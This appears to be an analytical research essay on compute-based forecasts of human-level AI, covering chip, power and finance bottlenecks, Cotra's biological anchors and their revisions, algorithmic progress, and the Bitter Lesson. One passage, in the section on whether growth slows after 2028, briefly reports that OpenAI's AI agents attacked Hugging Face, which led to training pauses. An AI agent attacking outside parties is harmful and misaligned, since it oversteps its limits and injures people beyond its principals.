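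Processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them running, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and its memory into one unit. In 2024, Epoch AI identified these as the immediate bottlenecks in chip production. It still expected, based on manufacturers' plans to expand, that developers could have about 100 million H100-equivalents for training by 2030, with a range of 20 million to 400 million.

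The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is still growing. It has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of further slowing but could not distinguish them from chance, and they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Demand seems to have grown even faster than supply, since the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

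The leading developers have outpaced the chip industry by taking a larger share of its output. OpenAI's data center capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold each year, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two companies together started with 20% and quadrupled their compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply of chips.

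### Money

Worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of the world's economic output. Investment by five large builders (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle) was on track to exceed the cash their businesses generate in the third quarter of the year, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Once it does, they have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building.

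Lenders have so far been willing to finance this growth. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, about $34.5 billion for equipment and $15.2 billion for five data centers. Broadcom, which benefits when Anthropic leases more of Google's AI chips, guaranteed most of the equipment loan. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee, which also ranks last for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

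The Information concluded the opposite, that capital has become the main bottleneck. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated that a gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion, and the consultancy McKinsey projects that demand for data centers could reach 156 GW by 2030. Together, these figures imply investment of up to $7.8 trillion.

Both conclusions can be right, because Anthropic's loans show only that investors will lend tens of billions of dollars, while the 30 GW site would cost about $1.5 trillion at Huang's price, more than the world's AI investment in 2026. The guarantees may also be weaker than they appear, because Broadcom and Google would have to honour them in a downturn that was also hurting their own sales of AI equipment.

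Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share of total AI computing power, quadrupling their computing power each year would require investment to more than double annually, even as chips get cheaper. Three doublings would take investment from $1 trillion in 2027 to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of the present American economy. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

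### What could developers train by 2030?

Epoch AI's best-known estimate, from 2024, is that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the largest run that each possible constraint would allow.

| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
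| Power at a single campus | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays within the run | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Delays limit training because the weights change in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra data helps less and less. Larger models therefore need more steps, and each step takes a minimum time no matter how many chips the developer has. This limit is well above the others, and Epoch AI expected power to run short first.

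Epoch AI estimated the power needed for a 2030 training run by scaling up from Llama 3.1, a Meta model that trained on 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and longer runs by a factor of three. Dividing 5,000 by the combined factor of 24 gives about 210 times Llama's power, or nearly 6 GW.

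As of late 2026, the projection still looks physically achievable. Grok 4, released in July 2025, was trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Growth of about threefold a year from there, which is slower than the trend Epoch AI started from, would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030. A training run of that size lasting 300 days, with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of the chips' rated speed, would need about ten million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's list of June 2026 includes a planned Meta site with 3.7 million in January 2028, so three such sites working together would be enough.

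It is less certain that anyone will devote that much hardware to a single run, because developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI has estimated that training accounts for only about a third of AI's power use. A run of this size would cover only the lowest of Cotra's estimates. It would provide 20 times her adjusted lifetime figure of 10²⁸ FLOP, but only a fiftieth of the 10³¹ FLOP she gave for training a brain-sized network on short examples.

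### Will growth slow after 2028?

Company plans suggest that computing power will keep growing rapidly for at least two more years. OpenAI forecasts internally that its capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Broadcom and its financial partners want to fund more than 20 GW of capacity for leading developers by the end of 2028.

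But growth already slows somewhat under the same plans. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW at the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5 times a year, compared with three times a year before. Epoch AI's June list showed no site overtaking Colossus 2 in computing power until October 2027, a gap of 15 months, whereas the record had been doubling every seven months.

The philosopher Toby Ord, in a 2026 discussion of his essays on AI and compute, expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". 80,000 Hours gives a reason to expect slower growth in at least the compute used for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning took a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it very quickly by moving chips from other work. It now takes more than half, so it can grow only about as fast as the total.

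In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI was more confident that growth could last to the end of the decade. It listed investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons growth might depart from the trend.

Developers can also choose to stop training. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face. In September, after another incident, it paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A two-week pause has little effect on growth, because compute that grows fourfold a year increases by only about 5% in that time, and the idle chips remain available afterwards. A pause of a year or more could do lasting damage to growth by delaying the revenue that developers need to pay for the next sites.

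Computing power would keep growing even if investment stopped rising. Companies would still add about $1 trillion of chips and buildings each year, and each new generation of chips would provide more computing power per dollar. But the total stock of computing power would grow by a smaller percentage each year, and the size of the largest training runs would depend more on how much computing power a dollar buys.

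## What dates has the argument produced, and how have they fared?

Most forecasters who used the argument put human-level AI between the 2020s and the 2050s, so almost none of their dates have passed. Their assumptions about computing are easier to check. Hans Moravec's forecast of hardware prices was close, while the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected far too much progress. Computing power and the methods for using it improved much faster than Ajeya Cotra assumed in her 2020 report, the most detailed forecast of this kind. Correcting for that brings her date forward from about 2050 to the early 2030s.

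### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec assumed that matching the brain takes 10¹³ operations per second and that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. By 1998 he had raised the requirement to 10¹⁴ instructions per second, which at the old pace would have pushed back the date for the personal computer by nearly seven years. But computers had started to improve faster, so he predicted an earlier date, in the 2020s.

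By the argument's arithmetic, a good personal computer of the late 1990s, which performed roughly 10⁹ instructions per second, was 100,000 times too slow. Closing that gap takes about 17 doublings, or 25 years at 18 months each, which gives a date of 2023.

Hardware nearly met this schedule. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and sold for around $30,000, so $1,000 bought about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. An instruction is not quite the same as a FLOP, but being off by a factor of three is a good result for a forecast made 24 years earlier. However, Moravec's date was for computers suitable for humanlike robots, and the robots would still need programs.

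Kurzweil made a similar calculation in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He also thought the doubling time was shrinking, from about three years early in the twentieth century to one year at its end. On that basis he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020. He expected machines to pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by 2029.

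At the H100's price, $1,000 bought about 1/600 of the computing power Kurzweil had predicted, even two years after his target date. The doubling time had lengthened rather than shrunk. But he had probably overestimated the brain's computing power too. With one signal per connection per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, his method gives 10¹⁴ operations per second, the same as Moravec's figure. The two errors partly cancel, so we can infer little about his 2029 forecast from the hardware miss. He had also allowed about nine years for the software to catch up, with no measured trend to base that on.

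Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and around that time settled on 2028 as his central date for human-level AI. He later explained that he expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anyone who found learning algorithms that could use them. This is an argument for premise 3 based on incentives. His date is still two years away.

### The Go projection

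Sutton projected that a computer would become world champion at Go in 2025, and the outcome is already known. He based the date on a chart that plotted conventional programs and programs using Monte Carlo search as separate lines. Monte Carlo programs play out many random continuations of a game and favour the moves that win most often. They had improved steadily since about 2005, and Sutton extended their line.

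AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 and Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in 2017. The projected date was therefore eight years too late, even on a strict reading of "world champion". Anyone who had extended the trend for conventional programs in 2004 would have been wrong by much more. Both trends described how fast a particular method was improving, and both stopped being useful when programmers found a better method.

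I would not read much more into the Go case than that. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can practise against itself millions of times. A program learning a new job has no comparable way to practise.

### How Cotra calculated a date

Cotra replaced the single figure for the brain with a probability distribution over the training compute required, built from her biological anchors. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the rest of her calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). It has three moving parts:

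- Better algorithms halve the compute required every two to three years.
- Better hardware halves the price of compute every two and a half years, starting from 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2020.
- The largest training budget reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, up to a ceiling of 1% of GDP.

The following calculation starts from her median estimate of the compute needed to train a brain-sized network on examples of medium length, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and assumes that this requirement halves every two and a half years.

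| Year | Compute required (FLOP) | FLOP per dollar | Cost of training | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 × 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ | $300 quadrillion | – |
| 2030 | 2 × 10³³ | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $1.2 quadrillion | $6 billion |
| 2040 | 1.2 × 10³² | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $4.6 trillion | $180 billion |
| 2044 | 4 × 10³¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ | $500 billion | $720 billion |

Somebody can therefore afford this training run in about 2044, though the ceiling on spending would delay it by only a few months. Cotra repeated the calculation across her whole distribution. The probability for each year is the share of the distribution that is affordable by then.

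She estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Her median is later than 2044 because she put more than a third of her probability on much larger requirements, or on every anchor being too low.

The model adds no extra time for finding an architecture. Karnofsky acknowledges that it "acts as if" compute were the only major obstacle, although developers also need suitable data and a way to give a model a huge number of attempts at the important tasks. He thought that factors the model leaves out could make AI arrive much earlier or much later than it implies.

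It made Alexander nervous that four of Cotra's six models gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the anchors differ by up to seventeen orders of magnitude. The forecasting site Metaculus had a median of 2052, and a survey of 352 AI experts had produced a date of 2062.

Much of the agreement among the anchors comes from their shared growth assumptions. They all assume that effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain from better methods, grows about 2.5-fold a year after 2025. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the estimated compute requirement moves the date by less than eight years, at least until spending reaches its ceiling. An error in the growth rate affects the date more because it lengthens or shortens the entire wait.

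Alexander also tested the model by changing several inputs at once, and the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift offers little reassurance about the model because his changes partly offset each other. He made algorithms improve faster, which brings the date closer, but he also made hardware improve more slowly and cut the maximum budget to a tenth, both of which push it back. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress would have been more informative.

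### The revisions of 2022 and 2023

In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate earlier, to about 2040. She gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. The largest reason for the change was that she now thought AI would need to do less. She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of the work of machine learning research would be enough, because AI that speeds up its own development would soon lead to AI that could do the rest.

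The lower target also changed how efficiently the model had to learn. In 2020, efficient learning of unfamiliar skills was Cotra's main reason for considering very long training examples. By 2022, she had seen little evidence that such training needed less compute than she had assumed, but she now thought the first transformative systems might not need to learn this way. Programming models trained on short examples could speed up research first, and she thought efficient learners would probably come later.

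Her median moved ten years closer, to 2040, partly because she stopped requiring something close to a human-like learner. The 2040 date is therefore not her estimate for when such a learner will arrive.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added AI's effect on research to the calculation. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023) replaces fixed rates of improvement in algorithms and hardware with rates that depend on how much money, human labour and AI labour go into research. AI contributes more labour as it becomes able to do more of the research tasks.

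To model this, Davidson defined a gap between AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that can perform all of them. His best guess was that crossing the gap would take 10,000 times as much effective compute. According to Open Philanthropy, that increase is the product of better software, more FLOP per dollar and more dollars per training run. Davidson expected AI to cross the gap in about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*.

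With Davidson's preferred settings, his model reached full automation in about 2040, assuming this required 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2022. According to Alexander, adding the feedback from AI research moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Unlike Cotra's revision, this one kept the target high. But the target was performing tasks, and Davidson counted a task as automatable if an organisation could make the necessary adjustments within a year. If a company spent eleven months adapting an AI model to process insurance claims, the task would count as automatable even though the AI hadn't learned the job as a new employee does.

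### The arithmetic of the error

By 2026, a median in the 2050s looked much too late to most people in the field. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander attributes the late date to an underestimate of growth in effective compute. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, with compute growing 3.6-fold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year.

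GPT-3, the largest language model in 2020, was trained with about 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra estimated that AGI would take roughly twelve orders of magnitude more. The number of years needed to close that gap is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. The table shows the effect of correcting each input separately. The expected growth of 3.6-fold a year includes a 1.3-fold improvement in algorithms, so compute itself would grow about 2.8-fold.

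| Growth in compute | Algorithmic progress | Combined growth | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (expected) | 1.3× (expected) | 3.6× | 22 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 1.3× (expected) | 4.7× | 18 |
| 2.8× (expected) | 3× (actual) | 8.3× | 13 |
| 3.6× (actual) | 3× (actual) | 10.7× | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the expected rates give a date of 2042 and the actual rates give 2032. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress removes almost nine of those ten years, which supports Alexander's claim that one badly estimated parameter caused most of the error.

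But even the expected rate gives 2042, a decade before Cotra's median. Much of the difference comes from her assumption that spending growth would slow after 2025, with budgets doubling only every two years. At that pace, her effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year and takes about 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude. Spending on the leading supercomputers has instead doubled every year. Her spending forecast was close for the first few years, as Alexander says, but her long-range date also depended on the slowdown, which had not happened by 2026.

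Alexander took his corrected figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who updated Davidson's model with data from Epoch AI. Crox's own comparison used slightly different numbers.

| Growth per year | Davidson's original settings | Crox's update |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training runs | 1.9× | 2.5× |
| Computation per dollar | very slow | 1.35× to 1.6× |
| Training compute | about 2× | 4× to 5× |
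| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.5× | 12× |

Crox's better growth figures alone moved the model's date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Also cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP moved it to about 2030. Alexander reports that the updated model predicts AGI in 2030, but presents this as the effect of the growth figures only.

Crox reached the lower requirement by working forward from existing systems. He judged that the best models of 2024, at about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, could automate around 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, going from automating 1% of tasks to automating all of them takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Starting from 2.5% leaves a little over five, which gives a requirement of 2 × 10³² effective FLOP.

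The 2.5% is an informed guess. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible, and tests of AI on research engineering suggested that the true figure was above zero but didn't determine it. His scenarios also varied the size of the gap and the pace of growth. In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026, which now looks very unlikely. In the conservative one, progress slows sharply and AI reaches that point in the mid-2030s.

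I think this weakens the claim that a single bad parameter was to blame. The growth rate was badly wrong, but replacing it only brings the date in Davidson's model to the mid-2030s. The rest of the move to 2030 depends on a new estimate of how much compute AGI needs, which the anchors were supposed to provide.

### Why a study of image recognition misled the forecast

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of her model. She relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They trained six image-recognition models released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network, on a standard collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The 2019 model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the compute needed to reach that accuracy had halved about every 16 months.

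That is an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, with the computing power required halving every two to three years, an improvement of between 1.26-fold and 1.41-fold a year. She reasoned, sensibly, that researchers could optimise directly for a simple benchmark like ImageNet but not for a transformative model that did not yet exist, and that such a model might also need separate advances in language, vision and movement.

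The adjustment went the wrong way. Astral Codex Ten cites later research showing that the measured speed of algorithmic progress varies tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was easy and researchers had already found most of the large savings, but frontier models still had a lot of room to improve.

Cotra's change to the study's rate and the gap between that rate and the threefold rate contributed about equally to the error. If Cotra had used the study's rate and kept her other assumptions, twelve orders of magnitude would have taken about 18 years rather than 22. The threefold rate would have cut almost five more years. At least two readers noticed the weakness early. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast for algorithms relied on one paper about image classifiers. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn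 of Apollo Research objected that the model understated uncertainty by using single values for algorithmic progress and hardware prices. He thought transformative AI was most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040.

The replacement figure may not be reliable either. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) traces the threefold rate to a study of models from 2012 to 2023. Its own estimate for 2023 to 2025 is between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, but this measures the fall in computing power needed to match a capability that another developer has already reached. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* puts progress at only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and the size of the model stay fixed.

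These figures differ partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts better data as well as better algorithms, and calls "algorithmic progress" a misleading name for the combination. Many individual algorithmic changes contribute little. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses five well-known refinements to language models that together reduced the compute required by a factor of less than 1.5.

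The forecast date depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic improvement. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a combined gain of twelve orders of magnitude takes 16 years when algorithms improve 1.6-fold a year and seven years when they improve 16-fold. Only the 1.6-fold rate isolates what researchers learned about designing a system of a given size, which is the part of progress closest to premise 3. A forecaster who uses the threefold rate must also assume that other sources of improvement, such as better data, will continue.

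### Was the method sound?

Alexander judges Cotra's forecast generously. In his view, progress since 2020 has come largely from more compute, and effective compute has been a useful way to measure it. Eliezer Yudkowsky had expected a new method to make the whole calculation irrelevant, but Alexander thinks none has appeared yet. He also thinks that with better values for one or two parameters, Cotra would have published in 2020 roughly the dates that many forecasters reached years later.

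Critics reply that the method could have produced almost any date. One reader recalls entering his own beliefs in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median near 2030. If the model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who fills it in, the forecast mainly reflects that person's beliefs rather than the biology.

A more technical objection is that multiplying rough guesses works only if each guess is reliably connected to the thing it stands for. When that holds, five guesses that are each wrong by about a factor of two in a random direction will typically give a product that is wrong by a factor of between four and five, which is good enough for many purposes. Critics say the evolution anchor does not meet this condition, because they see no reason why the calculations performed by ancient worms should indicate how much compute AGI needs. Averaging such a figure with others does not help if the same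 way of thinking produced them all.

Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so removing everything except a brain-sized network trained on examples lasting hours to days barely changes the result. This is a fair defence of the date, but in making it he concedes most of the criticism of the anchors. If removing the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors does not affect the forecast, they were not providing evidence for it. The remaining estimate depends on how long each training example must last, which nobody has measured.

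He also argues that developments since 2020 rule out the anchor based on very short examples, because AI can now do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. I don't think this follows, because Cotra's variable is the length of the training examples, not the length of the tasks the trained model can do. Models trained mainly to predict the next word can already do much longer tasks. Their success may suggest that short examples work better than she feared.

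The two sides also disagree about whether a new method has already arrived. Since 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before answering, which improves results by using more compute each time the model runs. Critics see this as the sort of change Cotra's model could not predict. Alexander calls it interesting but too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the error in her date, since faster growth in effective compute accounts for most of it without the new method. But her model has no variable for compute used after training, so the measurements he relies on could not show how much the method contributed.

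Karnofsky used the report more modestly, to set limits on dates, with mixed results. He put the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and said he would find it hard to sympathise with anyone who put the 2036 figure above 50%. By 2026, Alexander described serious opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Many informed people now put the probability by 2036 above 50%. They may be wrong, but Karnofsky's limit did little to narrow the range of dates that informed people consider plausible.

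### What has been tested so far

The corrected dates have not yet been tested. Crox's central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, his mean date is 2030, and calculating with 10.7-fold growth gives 2032. When Alexander says that the recalculated model "matches the current vibes", he is comparing it with other forecasts. Those forecasts may rely on the same data about compute, so even exact agreement would be weak evidence.

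Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, allows a rough check of Cotra's lower anchors. If algorithms had become three times as efficient each year since 2020, that was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with the methods Cotra assumed. This is ten times her adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸ FLOP, yet Grok 4 did not have an impact like the Industrial Revolution's. If efficiency had instead grown 1.6-fold a year, the equivalent would be about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and developers would not yet have reached even that anchor.

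On the faster assumption, a training run would reach 10³¹ FLOP, her figure for short examples, in about 2027, and her figure for medium examples in late 2030. Growth in compute may slow before then. If developers reach either figure without getting transformative AI, they won't be able to tell from the model whether they needed more compute or a different architecture.

Recent forecasters have mostly stopped using biology to estimate how much compute AI will need. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will fully automate coding, and estimates the compute needed from the length of coding tasks that AI can already complete. This bases the forecast on something researchers can measure, but it also makes the forecast less about learning. Alexander also shifts the focus from learning when he argues that AI need not handle projects lasting years, because a chain of employees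 who each stay less than a year can do valuable work. He may be right about the work, but each new employee still has to learn the job.

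## Does enough computing power lead to the right architecture?

More computing power makes good architectures easier to find and recognise, but nobody has shown that it lets us predict when they will be found. General learning methods have repeatedly overtaken hand-built ones once researchers had the hardware to run them. Some ideas were proposed decades before that hardware existed. In other cases, programmers took twenty years to write better programs for hardware that could already have run them.

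### Three versions of the premise

The boldest version of premise 3 is that software follows soon after the hardware is sufficient. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) made such a case for superhuman AI in the first third of this century. He started with the brain's processing power and when computers would match it, then considered how to create the software. Cotra's model adds no time for finding an architecture, which in practice amounts to much the same assumption.

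A more modest version is that growth in compute determines how quickly people find ideas. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI programs tend to improve as fast as researchers get access to faster machines. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has similarly argued that much of the work on software consists of adapting it to larger hardware. If so, software progress could lag behind hardware progress but still speed up or slow down with it.

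Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies brain-like AI, accept that a machine needs enough compute, but they don't think the growth of computing power shows when somebody will have the necessary idea.

The disagreement affects what to expect if growth in compute slows after 2028. If compute determines how quickly researchers make discoveries, the slowdown also delays discoveries. If compute is only a precondition, new ideas could keep coming at the old rate or not come at all, regardless of the slowdown. If the right software soon follows sufficient hardware, the slowdown matters only if the hardware is still insufficient.

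### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) is the best-known argument that hardware favours the right kind of method. Sutton wrote that over 70 years, AI researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but then progress levelled off, and eventually a simpler method that could use more computation overtook their work.

His first example is chess. Many researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search. According to Moravec, it examined 200 million positions a second on 256 specialised chips. Go followed about twenty years later, when the winning programs combined search with learning from games against themselves, which taught them to estimate how likely each position was to lead to a win.

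Speech recognition followed the same pattern. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of unseen states with probabilities estimated from recordings. The statistical methods won. Deep neural networks, which use even less built-in knowledge and more computation, later replaced them. In computer vision, early programs looked for edges and simple solid shapes, while modern networks learn which features to look for.

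Sutton attributes the pattern to the length of a research project. Over two or three years, the computing power available to a researcher changes little, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that cannot use it fall behind.

These cases support Sutton's claim in his 2015 talk that programmers need to write only a general learning procedure. In the essay, he calls such procedures "meta-methods" and names search and learning as the two kinds that seem to improve without limit as computation grows.

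But this history is little help in predicting timing, because in each case Sutton compares methods after somebody had found a way to use the computation. Go is an example of how long that can take. Deep search was already strong enough to win at chess in 1997, but Go programs needed Monte Carlo search and then deep networks trained through self-play. Hardware also improved enormously over those years, so we can't tell from this example whether the delay was due to a lack of computing power or a lack of ideas.

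Which methods count as general is also partly a matter of judgment. Sutton notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution reflects the human idea that a cat looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right. Vision researchers discarded most of the knowledge they had built into their systems but kept this small piece, which mattered a great deal. Anyone building a human-like learner has to work out which small pieces to keep, and more computation does not identify them in advance.

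In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, a 2025 reprint of Sutton's essay, the economist Brad DeLong says he thinks its lesson holds for problems close enough to search and learning, but that other problems may need different tools. The lesson seems to apply to human-like learning, since that is a learning problem. But Sutton's examples are programs that learned one fixed task, often from more practice than a person could get in a lifetime, so they are weaker evidence about learning many tasks in sequence from little practice.

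### Ideas that waited for hardware

Another kind of evidence is that some methods researchers had given up on later worked on faster machines. Moravec argued that AI had looked like a failure mostly because its computers had not become faster. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program stayed near one million instructions per second. Research groups had used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s but were working on $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s, so falling budgets cancelled out the progress in hardware.

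After 1990 the power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 million instructions per second by 1998. Programs began to read printed text and recognise continuous speech, and robots drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem-proving program ran for five weeks and proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

Chess programs improved steadily through the decades when the rest of AI stalled. Because chess was prestigious, computer companies kept lending chess programmers their best machines. Moravec attributes the programs' improvement to a handful of good ideas, found by trial and error, and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a program could examine. The contrast with the rest of AI suggests that computing power helped, but chess also had fixed rules and an exact rating system, which made it easier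 to tell which ideas were good.

Computing power also changed which ideas were worth using. On computers running one million instructions per second, the best vision programs were hand-written and used little computation. At a hundred million, programs had so many adjustable settings that learning from examples set them better than programmers could. Programs that read printed text changed this way within a few years. In the late 1980s they used hand-made detectors for parts of letters, and their successors learned unusual typefaces from samples.

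Backpropagation is the most important example of an idea that came before the computing power it needed. Researchers use it to train modern networks by working out how each weight contributed to an error, starting at the output and moving back through the layers. They were already using it in the 1980s, but only on networks about three layers deep, because in deeper ones the correction faded away or grew out of control before it reached the early layers. In 2012 AlexNet, which was trained with backpropagation on the ImageNet photographs using graphics chips, won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

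Better methods had also been missing, however. In 2006 Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov showed that training a deep network one layer at a time could give it starting weights from which backpropagation worked. As late as 2007, the leading entry in a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings combined the outputs of 107 separate models, because its makers had no good way to turn the same computation into one better model. Progress required an old idea, some newer ones, more data and faster chips.

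This history is encouraging for premise 3 in one respect, because the missing ingredient for human-like learning may already exist in a neglected paper and may have performed badly only because its inventors had too little computing power. But people remember the ideas that eventually worked, and nobody has counted the methods from the 1980s that received a million times more computation and still failed.

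### Where improvements in algorithms come from

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in measuring how compute and ideas depend on each other. It was written to explain the results of the study behind the threefold annual rate, in which Anson Ho and others estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

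If an old training method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance and a new one needs only *C*/*f*, Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as *f*. Most earlier work treated *f* as fixed for each invention, but they let it depend on *C*, so that an invention could be worth more in a large training run than in a small one.

They first took a small language model and reverted its modern components to their older forms, one at a time. Most components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as a pre-2017 one. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, but the improvements overlapped. Adding other researchers' estimates for better data and a few further inventions still gave a total gain of less than 100 times, far below 22,000.

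The Transformer needs less compute than the LSTM, the usual design for language before 2017, but the gap is smaller in smaller training runs. An LSTM reads a passage one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it, processes the tokens together and lets the calculation for each token draw directly on earlier ones. To reach an easy performance target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer. It needed 29 times as much to reach a harder target, and an estimated 77 times as much at the scale of training runs in 2017.

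Extrapolating to a typical large run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, they attribute the total gain to three sources:

| Source | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer | 352× |
| Dividing compute better between model size and data | 3.7× |
| All the other improvements combined | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the Transformer accounts for 72% of this total, or 88% when combined with the better balance between model size and data. Improvements to the Transformer's components after 2017 barely changed how its performance grew with compute.

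These results support the claim that compute sets the pace of progress. An invention that improves efficiency eightfold in a small experiment may improve it by a factor of hundreds in a large one, so researchers with small computers can underestimate it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some algorithms might even look worse than existing ones until someone tests them at large scale. On this view, more compute helps researchers recognise a good architecture as well as run it.

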